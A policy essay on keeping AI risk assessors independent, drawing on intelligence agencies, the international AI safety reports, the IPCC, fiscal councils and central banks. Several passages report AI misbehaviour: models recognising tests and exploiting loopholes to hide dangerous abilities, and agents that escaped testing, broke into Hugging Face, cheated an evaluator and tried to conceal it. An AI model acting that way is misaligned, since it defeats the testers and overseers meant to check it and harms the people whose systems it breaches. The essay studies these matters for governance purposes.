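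Britain had a public dispute about conflicts of interest in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, which spends public money on ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal, in which an official stays out of decisions that affect their own interests.

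The head of a testing institute should usually not hold shares in AI companies. A junior tester with shares in Anthropic can work on chemistry tests of other companies' models, but a director with the same shares can't easily recuse herself. Most of the institute's important reports compare companies, and a bad result for OpenAI may benefit her as much as a good one for Anthropic.

Existing rules address officials' financial interests better than their career ambitions. American officials commit a crime if they work on a matter in which they have a financial stake, unless they obtain a waiver or an exemption applies. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from working on specific matters involving a recent employer for a year. After leaving, senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year, but they can take a job at a company the agency tests. British rules can delay a senior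 civil servant's new job or restrict what she does in it for up to two years, though the government has few means of enforcing them.

### Remedies and intelligence practice

Congress limited the FBI director to a single ten-year term in 1976, partly so that the director would not depend on any one president. James Comey had served less than four years when Trump dismissed him, and Christopher Wray resigned in early 2025 after Trump had named a successor. The directors of the CIA and of national intelligence have no fixed term. The experience of the intelligence agencies therefore only weakly supports fixed terms, but a term does make an early departure conspicuous. If Fall had been appointed for four years, the Commerce Department could not have called his job temporary. The term should not be renewable, because otherwise its holder will spend the last year trying to please whoever can renew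 it.

Allowing dismissal only for cause, such as misconduct or incapacity, would give stronger protection if governments respected it. Intelligence agencies offer little precedent, since the CIA's director can dismiss any employee when he considers it in the national interest. Inspectors general have a weaker safeguard, which requires the president to give Congress notice and detailed reasons before removing one. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counts 17 inspectors general whom Trump fired in breach of these rules. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* objects that strong job protection discourages agencies from hiring technical staff. That is a fair concern about ordinary testers, but it hardly applies to a single director. An AI body could at least be required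 to publish the reasons for removing its director.

Intelligence practice supports cooling-off periods. American law makes many former intelligence officers wait 30 months before working for a foreign government, the kind of organisation they used to assess. Government AI testers would be in a similar position if they went to work for AI companies. The wait is a greater burden in AI, however, because a researcher who spends two years away from frontier models loses much of her value to employers, and she may refuse the government job to avoid it. Six months on full pay would be long enough for most of the secrets she knows to go out of date. It would do less to stop testers from hoping for a job at a company they assess, so the director should wait longer than her staff.

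Disclosing interests takes little effort. American intelligence officers in sensitive posts already report their finances, but confidentially, so their agency can manage a conflict but readers don't know about it. AI institutes should publish the shares, recent employers and major funders of those who approve reports. A declaration can't show that someone hopes to work at Google, but it would have let Burns's critics and defenders argue about his actual interests in Anthropic.

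The institute can take secondees from outside employers, as is common in intelligence work. Reich, on loan from Stanford, had a professorship to return to if he displeased someone. But a government can remove secondees without dismissing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Bill Pulte, the acting intelligence director, told several dozen officers on loan to his office that they were going back to their home agencies. Universities are better lenders than companies for this work. IFP supports a proposed foundation through which industry and charities could fund fellowships at NIST, but some fellows might then owe their posts to the companies they were testing.

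Protected channels for dissent have the most support from intelligence practice, because Zulauf, as ombudsman, documented bias among both analysts and their superiors. These channels also need protection from the government they may embarrass. According to CBPP, the administration cut off funding for the inspectors general's council, and the council's whistleblower portals closed. AISI's staff already have a channel outside their department, since civil servants can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission about being asked to breach their code of conduct. This would help a tester whose minister ordered her to change a number, but it would not address cases where a tester lowered the number without being told to.

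## International scientific reports on AI risk

A government can replace the head of its own testing institute, but it has much less power over a hundred scientists from thirty countries, most of whom don't work for it. Two groups now write international assessments of AI, and both rely partly on having such a wide range of authors for their independence. For more than three decades, by contrast, climate scientists have needed governments to agree to every sentence of their main conclusions.

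### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 backed a shared report on the science of AI risk, and Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed in autumn 2025, and the second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

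A team of more than thirty wrote that edition under Bengio, two lead writers and the heads of the chapters (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. The nominees could give "technical feedback only", which the writers used where they thought it appropriate, so a government's nominee could point out a wrong figure but couldn't remove a sentence. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

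The secretariat is less international than the authorship. Nine of its fourteen members come from AISI and the other five from Mila, the Quebec research institute to which Bengio belongs. Britain therefore pays at least part of the cost, and the British Crown owns the publication. AISI has since moved into the prime minister's office. The secretariat doesn't decide the findings, but a British government that disliked them could withdraw its staff without consulting the other countries. Nothing suggests that the government has considered doing so.

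Some findings in the 2026 report must have been unwelcome to some of its sponsors. The report warned that pre-release testing had become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit their loopholes, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Britain's institute exists largely to run such tests, though it could also use the finding to ask for more money. The report also said that several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and that most efforts to manage such risks remained voluntary. That is awkward for an American administration that describes AI regulation as a burden. The report was more tactful about cyberattacks. Its list of the year's main developments mentions "state-associated groups" that use AI, but doesn't name the states.

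The second edition is also narrower than the first. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. The stated reasons are that uncertainty is greatest there and that the UN's panel can cover the rest. This is a sensible division of labour, but the narrower scope also resembles the change British ministers made to AISI's mandate a year earlier. Bengio attributes the narrowing only to "extensive consultation", so readers can't tell who asked for it.

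The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, as Bengio confirmed when it was published. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. The report therefore kept most of its American expertise but lost the endorsement of the government with the most influence over frontier developers. If publication had required every government's consent, the United States could have blocked it.

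### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, passed without a vote on 26 August 2025. Over months of negotiation, diplomats tightened its exclusion of military AI. The second draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing an earlier agreement. The third draft added that the resolution did not cover military AI. The fourth extended the exclusion to the panel's own activities, and this wording survived. The panel can study how AI might help a terrorist make a pathogen, but it considers the same danger outside its mandate where armed forces are involved.

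More than 2,600 people were candidates for the forty seats. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital office and UNESCO had reviewed them. He recommended forty, no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years from February 2026. According to the United Nations record, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

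The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The Philippine Inquirer reported that she also criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine supported the panel but worried that the expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The complaint about transparency has some basis, because the Assembly voted on all forty names together, and a government that objected to one person had to accept or oppose the whole list, or abstain.

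Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must disclose conflicts of interest. According to its first report (2026), each has also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. But members may come from companies and governments, as Minkara of the UN's Washington office notes, whereas the EU's AI Act panel excludes employees of AI providers. A promise to refuse instructions does little about an employee's wish to please her employer. The limit of two members per nationality offers better protection, since a government that controlled both would have only 5% of the seats.

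Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy, gave the panel money or other help. UN officials run the secretariat, but the staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel on content. The UN has no right to review or approve the findings.

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after about three months' work, and a brief on AI agents on 21 September. In the July report, the panel was blunt about the concentration of computing power, estimating that the United States has 75% of the total in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and warning that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". It was more discreet about elections. It described telephone calls in which a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" urged people not to vote in a primary, but did not name President Biden. It also described a case in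 which a court annulled a presidential election, but named Romania only in a footnote.

The two international reports may not be independent confirmations of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the UN panel behind the other with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two more members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to Bengio's report. The UN panel cites that report, and both groups describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers must act before the evidence is complete. Choosing authors from many countries guards against one government's preferences, but much less against an opinion shared by AI researchers across those countries.

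### How governments approve climate summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has 195 member governments. Scientists write its long reports and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without line-by-line editing.

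The delegates have sometimes softened the science. In Brussels in 2007, the authors wanted to express "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting natural systems around the world. China and Saudi Arabia objected, and the approved sentence gave no confidence level.

The cuts were larger in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's text on the subject. They could agree only after removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable. Stavins saw a conflict of interest, because many of the delegates also negotiated climate treaties. Governments also removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who helped write the report, argued in *Science* that such groupings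 had political implications, since negotiators might use them to decide which countries should do more. The delegates therefore had a real argument about how the data were presented, but the graphs stayed only in the full report, so policymakers who read just the summary did not see the data.

In a 2016 study, Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts of summaries from the same round of reports and found that, despite deletions, the text tended to get longer during approval. Delegates who ask what a sentence means can prompt its drafters to explain it better.

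Defenders of the process also argue that it binds governments, because a delegation that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the science afterwards. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming gives this argument mixed support. Governments approved its summary in October, though the United States declared that acceptance did not mean endorsement. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Yet in Glasgow in 2021 almost two hundred governments agreed to a text that repeated one of the report's main conclusions, that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. The United States had a new president by then, so the earlier approval doesn't fully explain the agreement. But diplomats who wanted the figure in the text could point out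 that every government had already accepted it.

### Control by authors or endorsement by states

Adding countries to a report can protect or weaken it, depending on whether each one has a veto. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of insisting on deleting a particular sentence, and governments decide independently. If one objection is enough to delete it, the sentence has a 74% chance of surviving 30 governments and a 14% chance of surviving 195. These figures exaggerate the losses, because real delegates bargain over wording and most sentences upset nobody. But a sentence that names a country or a company is much more likely than most to meet an objection.

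When authors control the text, each extra country adds expertise and makes the group harder for any one government to dominate. The drawback is that governments can ignore the result, as the United States has done with the second edition of Bengio's report.

Government endorsement matters more for climate change than for AI. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement needs nearly every country to take part. According to the UN panel, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. Line-by-line approval would give almost two hundred governments a veto in order to win the support of two, one of which voted against appointing the panel. Approval would also take time. The IPCC's main reports come out every five to seven years, whereas the UN panel published its brief on OpenAI's escaped agents about two months after the incident.

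It is therefore better for authors to control AI reports, but governments could still take a position on the findings. The UN could ask each government to reply in writing within sixty days, listing the findings it disputes and why. A government could not change the text by disputing a finding, and it would have a harder time later denying one it had accepted. Many would probably reply politely without discussing the findings, but the replies would be public, so readers could see which findings a government had not addressed.

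### When the dangerous model comes from a member state

Suppose researchers in three countries find that a commercially available AI model gives a novice substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. The model's maker is the most valuable company in its country, and the government there has promised that the company will create thousands of jobs. The company denies the finding.

If governments had to approve the text, that country's delegation would object to the sentence, perhaps reasonably arguing that the experiments were small. Delegates might settle on "some available models may lower barriers to misuse", which would be true but wouldn't help a health ministry decide which model to worry about. Under the rules of Bengio's report, the government's nominee could make the same criticism, and the writers would have to consider it, but they could still name the model.

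The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already published something similar. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* described how the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide this. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gave the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The American government had no power to remove either company's name.

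But OpenAI's case was easier than the hypothetical one. The agents were still being tested when they escaped, so nobody had to say that the company was selling a dangerous product. Both companies had already disclosed the incident, and METR had investigated it. The panel based its brief on those accounts and on wider research. If OpenAI had said nothing, the panel could not have demanded its records.

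Both international groups mainly summarise evidence that others have produced, which limits what independent authors can do. A state that can't veto the text may still be able to withhold much of the evidence. Suppose the company's home government has tested the virus-growing model and kept the results secret. Without the three foreign teams, the authors would have little to summarise. The American testing centre's silence about leading American models could therefore weaken an international report, even though the United States can't edit it.

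Authors can also choose mild wording without government involvement. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticize the panel for treating the OpenAI incident mainly as a fault in the model. They see it as a failure of testing and oversight by a company, and they prefer corporate liability to technical remedies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, also criticizes the July report's definition of AI, which leaves out the people who build it. He thinks the panel tried to be neutral but ended up being political.

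Tucker and colleagues have a point about language, because a sentence saying that an agent "cheats" leaves out the manager who approved the test. But they also quote the panel's statement that such behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices", and the press release named poor security as a cause alongside the agents' goals. The panel also discussed liability as an option, but it couldn't have recommended a new liability law because its mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy.

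A government may worry more about how others use a finding than about how it is worded. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, mostly repeated the panel's press release but added that Hugging Face and OpenAI were both American. The addition was accurate, and an American newspaper would probably mention that a company was Chinese. Still, an official in Washington who already distrusts the UN could see the brief as help for a rival. The panel could best answer that suspicion by writing just as plainly about a Chinese company when the evidence justifies it.

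### Consensus wording and recorded dissent

Unlike a National Intelligence Estimate, the UN panel's July report doesn't record members' dissents. The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. One member therefore can't block a finding, but readers can't see which findings were disputed or how many members disagreed. In its September brief, quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the panel wrote that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. Readers can't tell from this whether the panel's forty members were evenly split or nearly unanimous.

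Consensus wording can understate a danger even when no government has interfered. In 2007 the IPCC's authors could not agree how much faster the ice sheets might flow into the sea. They projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, leaving out future rapid changes in ice flow. They noted the omission in the summary, but people often quoted the range without mentioning it. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), argued that climate scientists tend to make cautious predictions because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. If the report had included a dissent with a higher figure and the reasoning behind it, that would have helped people who plan sea walls, even if the figure had later proved too high.

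Dissent is riskier for a scientist on an international panel than for an intelligence agency. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented over Iraq in 2002 as an institution, whereas a panel member would dissent alone. If the panel printed dissenters' names, everyone could also see who had not dissented, and a government could press its two nationals to object whenever the panel criticised one of its companies. Members who have to return home are safer if the report refers only to "broad consensus". A government could also quote a favourable dissent as if it were the main finding, as US government lawyers did with the FBI's view of Tren de Aragua.

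The panel could avoid some of this by publishing how many members held each view and why, without naming them. In the invented case, it might write that 34 members thought the model gave novices substantial help, while six thought the experiments were too artificial to show this. Health officials would learn the main finding and its weakest point. They might also reasonably want to know whether the six came from six different countries, or whether two were from the company's home country. The panel would withhold this because, with at most two members from each country, disclosing it would come close to naming the dissenters.

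## Fiscal councils and central banks as models

An international panel keeps governments out of its text partly by drawing authors from dozens of countries, which a national testing institute can't do. Governments have more experience of protecting national bodies in public budgets and monetary policy. A fiscal council checks the government's budget plans and forecasts independently of the finance ministry. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counts 54 of them at the end of 2024. Most rich countries also have a central bank that sets interest rates without ministers' approval.

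### Why governments gave up control

A finance ministry has to forecast growth and tax revenue before the government decides what to spend. If it forecasts strong growth, a tax cut looks affordable, and the minister takes the credit long before the deficit appears. The ministry can do this without falsifying anything, by picking a forecast near the top of the range the evidence supports.

Governments face a similar temptation with interest rates. If one cuts them before an election, firms may hire more people within months, while most of the price rises come after the vote. The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 why this eventually fails even for the government. In a simplified version of their model, π is inflation, e is the inflation people expect, and b is the political value of surprising them. The government wants to minimise ½π² − b(π − e), so its best choice is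 π = b, whatever people expect. But workers and shopkeepers can predict this and raise wages and prices in advance, which removes the surprise. If b is 4, the country has 4% inflation and no extra jobs. A central banker who gained nothing from a surprise would deliver the same number of jobs with no inflation, so a government loses little by letting such a banker set rates.

### Evidence on budget forecasts

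Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. On average, governments expected more growth and healthier budgets than they got. De Rugy, in *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts*, puts the average error in budget balance forecasts at 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. In an economy of £3 trillion, the last figure is £45 billion. Errors normally grow as forecasts look further ahead, but unbiased forecasts should be too pessimistic about as often as they are too optimistic.

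Frankel also found more bias during booms, which ministries assumed would last. NBER's *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011) summarises his argument that this complacency contributed to tax cuts, higher spending and deficits. Bad luck may explain part of the pattern, because hardly anyone predicted the 2008 financial crisis, which made forecasts from the preceding boom look too optimistic.

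Chile went through the same crisis, however, and its official forecasts weren't overoptimistic even in booms. Since 2000, independent panels of experts have estimated the long-run trends that determine how much the government may spend. Frankel thinks the panels may have solved the problem. Chile ran surpluses from 2002 to 2007 and could afford to spend more in the recession that followed. But Chile is only one country, and high copper prices made saving easier.

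The euro countries had a limit on deficits, but their governments made their own forecasts, which Frankel found were even more biased than other countries'. A government could comply for the time being by forecasting a deficit below the limit. AI testers could be similarly tempted to rate a model's risk "high" instead of "severe" if a "severe" rating automatically delayed its release.

In *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) compared many countries and found that those with a council had more accurate and "possibly less optimistic" forecasts, and complied better with their own budget rules. They call this evidence tentative because many councils are new and they differ from one another. A government that already wants honest budgets is also more likely to create a council, so councils may explain only part of the difference.

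Fiscal councils usually can't stop a government from spending. In *Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma and Debrun model how a council could still reduce deficits. Even a well-meaning government may overspend if voters can't distinguish good budgeting from bad. A council that helps voters tell the difference increases the electoral reward for good budgeting. A related article for VoxEU proposes scoring the design of councils to judge whether governments created them to inform voters or to serve as smokescreens. An AI assessor would also depend on its readers to influence the government.

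### Evidence on inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation. Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged between 7% and 9%. Growth and unemployment were no worse in countries with independent banks.

This doesn't prove that independence lowered inflation. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have voted out any government that let prices rise, whoever set interest rates. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms, which dislike inflation, lobby for both an independent central bank and low inflation. Their influence could explain why the two go together, and could help explain why Cukierman and colleagues found the link between central bank laws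 and inflation only in industrial countries.

Changes within one country are better evidence. When Britain's new government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997, investors immediately lowered their expectations of inflation, judging by bond prices. In Turkey, by contrast, President Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, one two days after a rate rise. The bank later cut rates while prices were climbing, and annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices had risen everywhere, but few countries had inflation nearly as high.

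### The British and American budget offices

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) began work in 2010 and has had its own statute since 2011. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) dates from 1974, when Congress was fighting President Nixon over spending and wanted figures that didn't come from the White House.

| | OBR | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Report on the public finances objectively and impartially, with full discretion over how | Estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves |
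| Publication | At least two forecasts a year, on dates the chancellor chooses | Yearly budget outlook due by 15 February |
| Information | Legal right to government information it reasonably needs | Legal power to obtain data directly from departments |
| Head | Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss | Leaders of Congress appoint for four years; either chamber can remove |
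| Errors | Must assess its past forecasts every year | Regularly compares its forecasts with results |

The error reviews show that an independent forecaster can be wrong in the same direction for years. The OBR repeatedly expected British productivity to recover faster than it did, and in November 2025 it lowered its forecast of productivity growth. Nobody has shown that ministers caused the mistake. Because the OBR publishes its forecast errors, critics could point to the pattern and the OBR had to explain it.

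The OBR also made it easier to check how a chancellor had used its work. Early in November 2025, Rachel Reeves gave a speech preparing voters for tax rises and stressed the weak productivity forecast. The OBR later published a letter showing that it had told her before the speech that she was on course to meet her main borrowing rule by about £4 billion. Her critics accused her of misleading the public. She replied, reasonably, that £4 billion was too small a margin, but voters could judge that reply only because the letter revealed what she had known. The OBR's chairman, Richard Hughes, resigned three days after the letter appeared, but over the accidental early release of the budget documents.

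The law forbids the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility from considering alternative policies, and the US Congressional Budget Office doesn't make recommendations. Kendall would have found these limits frustrating, but they make it harder for politicians to accuse either office of campaigning for a different budget. An AI assessor could likewise report how often a model's safeguards fail without advising whether to allow its sale.

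A government can still avoid the assessment. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced £45 billion of tax cuts after declining the OBR's offer of a forecast. Its borrowing costs jumped, and Truss resigned within weeks. The missing forecast made investors more nervous, though they also worried about the size of the cuts and the cost of an energy subsidy. Under a 2024 law, the OBR can assess a large package of measures even if the chancellor doesn't ask.

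Politicians can also change the baseline used to measure a policy's effects. In 2025 Senate Republicans measured their tax and spending bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue. The CBO estimated that the final law would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law, but reduce them by about $0.4 trillion compared with the Senate's baseline. Supporters of that baseline argued that keeping a tax rate people already pay isn't a new tax cut. The CBO published both estimates, so readers could see how much depended on the assumption.

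### How governments have weakened these bodies

Hungary's first fiscal council, led by the former International Monetary Fund (IMF) economist György Kopits, had a professional staff and criticised the budget in public. After Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, his government took away the council's staff and most of its money. It then filled the council with the heads of the central bank and the state audit office, plus a chair chosen by the president. The new constitution gave this council a veto over budgets that would break the country's debt rule, so it had more legal power than the old one but hardly any staff to analyse budgets. The IMF's *Fiscal Council Dataset* covers councils' legal arrangements but not whether governments respect them in practice, so a comparison based on it could miss much of what Hungary lost.

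Serving the legislature protects an assessor from ministers, but not from legislators or their officials. Kevin Page, Canada's first parliamentary budget officer, published an estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan a few days before the 2008 election. His office had expected C$2.8 million for the following year but then learned that it would get C$1.8 million. The office was part of the parliamentary library, whose managers thought Page was acting too independently. The office later got the money back, and a 2017 law separated it from the library and gave its head a seven-year term.

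On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), hours after it reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. He said the numbers were "rigged" to make him look bad, but offered no evidence. Large revisions are a fair subject for criticism, and Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican who had complained about them for a year, welcomed the dismissal. But the commissioner does not help produce the estimates and sees them only shortly before release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage of Firing of BLS Commissioner McEntarfer, August–September 2025* (2025). The law set her term at four years "unless sooner removed", so it did not protect her from dismissal.

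McEntarfer's dismissal doesn't seem to have changed the bureau's numbers. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no evidence of manipulation since, and the bureau has announced job losses in several months. On the day the Senate confirmed her successor, the bureau published the largest downward revisions since those that led to her dismissal. It calculates its figures from thousands of survey returns by a published method, so one frightened official can't easily bias them. An AI tester choosing between "some" and "substantial" help for a criminal could bias the result much more easily.

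The successor, Brett Matsumoto, has worked at the bureau since 2015. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau, but withdrew him when some Republicans objected. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it beforehand, with the supporting research. But the bureau may be losing the ability to do its work. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and it had stopped calculating about 350 price indexes because it lacked the resources. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that staffing and purchasing power had fallen across the federal statistical agencies.

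### The Supreme Court on dismissal

Congress could have required a good reason for dismissing the labour statistics commissioner, but the Supreme Court has since made such protection much less reliable. On 29 June 2026, it ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, even though the law required a cause, overturning a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that, because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, he must be able to remove officials who use it, for instance by writing binding rules, judging cases or suing companies. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will too.

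The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She denies it, and prosecutors haven't charged her. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while she challenges the dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), they held that a governor is entitled to notice and a chance to respond, and that the protection fits a tradition going back to the national banks of the 1790s. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) also recognises the danger of self-censorship, because a governor who could be removed for any past misstep would weigh that risk when voting.

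The ruling didn't settle whether Trump has good cause to remove Cook. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) notes that the chief justice left him free to try again with a proper procedure. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry", saying he had a duty to remove subordinates who can't be trusted to tell the truth. Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Cook's lawyers called the committee a façade for a decision already made and refused in November to let her appear at a December hearing.

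So far the Federal Reserve has kept its independence in practice. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Fed raised interest rates in September under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed chairman that year, even though Trump wanted lower rates. Still, the Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation of Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, which it closed in April. Future governors will know that they may be investigated after an unpopular vote.

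In her dissent in the FTC case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only an agency that deals with money should escape the rule. If the exception depends on institutions from the 1790s, a new AI testing institute can't qualify by being equally important.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Governments find out fairly quickly whether a budget forecast was right, and most central banks target an inflation rate that statisticians publish every month. AI assessors get similar feedback on what models can do, but almost none on rare catastrophes, where even the calibration tests described earlier would take centuries. The forecasters Frankel studied were most biased in their longest-range forecasts. If AI assessors behave the same way, their judgments about long-run dangers will be their least reliable.

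Slow feedback also weakens a government's reason to bind itself. Suppose 80% of AI models are safe enough for hospitals. If ministers make the institute clear every model, a hospital that knows this learns nothing from a clearance and still has a one-in-five chance of buying an unsafe model. An independent institute that cleared only safe models would let the hospital buy with confidence, so a government eager to spread AI would gain by giving up control. But hospitals might take years to notice lax clearances, whereas people notice loose monetary policy when shop prices rise. In the meantime, a minister could enjoy the benefits of lax clearances.

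Budget offices get most of their data from the government, and a central bank can require commercial banks to report to it, so both can do their main work without a company's consent. AI testers outside the EU need that consent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also relies mostly on voluntary answers for its payroll survey, but it asks about 120,000 businesses and public agencies, so one refusal hardly matters. If one of five leading AI companies refuses, the testers lose a fifth of what they are supposed to assess.

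A central bank also makes decisions, while an assessor only reports. Elected governments can accept an independent central bank partly because they or the law set its goal. In Britain, the government sets a target of 2% inflation and the Bank chooses how to reach it. No parliament has said what chance of an AI disaster it would tolerate, and nobody could measure whether a regulator was meeting such a target. If an independent board decided which models companies could release, it would have to choose the acceptable risk itself. That choice belongs to politicians, so fiscal councils are the better model for AI assessment.

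Finally, many people with money at stake read economic figures. The American Statistical Association counted at least 86 news outlets that covered McEntarfer's dismissal in the first four days. It found eleven articles, plus public radio coverage, about the government's removal six months earlier of Peggy Carr, who ran its education statistics. The association says the outcry over McEntarfer probably helped stop Antoni's confirmation. Reports that CAISI was no longer allowed to publish led to a few letters from Congress, but investors did not sell government bonds in response. An AI assessor would be harder to silence if insurers used its ratings to price cyberattack insurance, because they would notice immediately if the ratings stopped.

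### An AI assessor built like a budget office

Most of the OBR's and CBO's protections would still work for AI risk assessment. A legislature could create an assessment office by statute, require it to test frontier models and let it start tests without being asked. The office would publish on a timetable like the one proposed earlier for test results. It would have a legal right to other government bodies' relevant findings, including classified ones, so that ministries couldn't withhold evidence that ministers had. It would report on models' abilities and safeguards without recommending what to do about them.

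The office's technical staff would approve changes to its tests and announce them in advance, as Matsumoto promised for labour statistics. This would stop a new director from quietly dropping a test that a favoured company's model keeps failing. For tests that must stay secret, the office could publish a dated summary of what changed and show the details to a legislative committee.

The annual error review needs more adjustment. Six months after each report, the office could compare its findings with what outside researchers had since got the same model to do. Suppose the office reported that a model completed 12 steps of a simulated attack, and outsiders with better tools later reached 20. That alone wouldn't show bias, because testing methods improve and most early findings will be too low. But if the office regularly underestimated domestic models by eight steps and foreign ones by two,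 it would need to explain the difference.

The office would also need money that its critics can't cut after a report they dislike. The Federal Reserve funds itself from its own income, which an AI assessor wouldn't have. The legislature could fund the office for five years at a time, or charge frontier developers a fixed sum that the tax authority collects. Charging a share of their revenue would be worse, because the office's budget would grow with the industry it assesses. A majority could still repeal either arrangement, as Hungary's did with its first fiscal council, but it would have to do so openly.

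In the United States, an office inside the executive branch could have the power to demand AI models from companies, but the more it acts against them, the more likely the courts are to let the president dismiss its head at will. If the office only tested and reported, a court might accept some protection from dismissal, since the Supreme Court didn't define the limits of executive power. The court also left open how far Congress can protect officials whom a department head appoints, such as the director of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, so a duty to publish by a certain date may last longer than a director's protection from dismissal.

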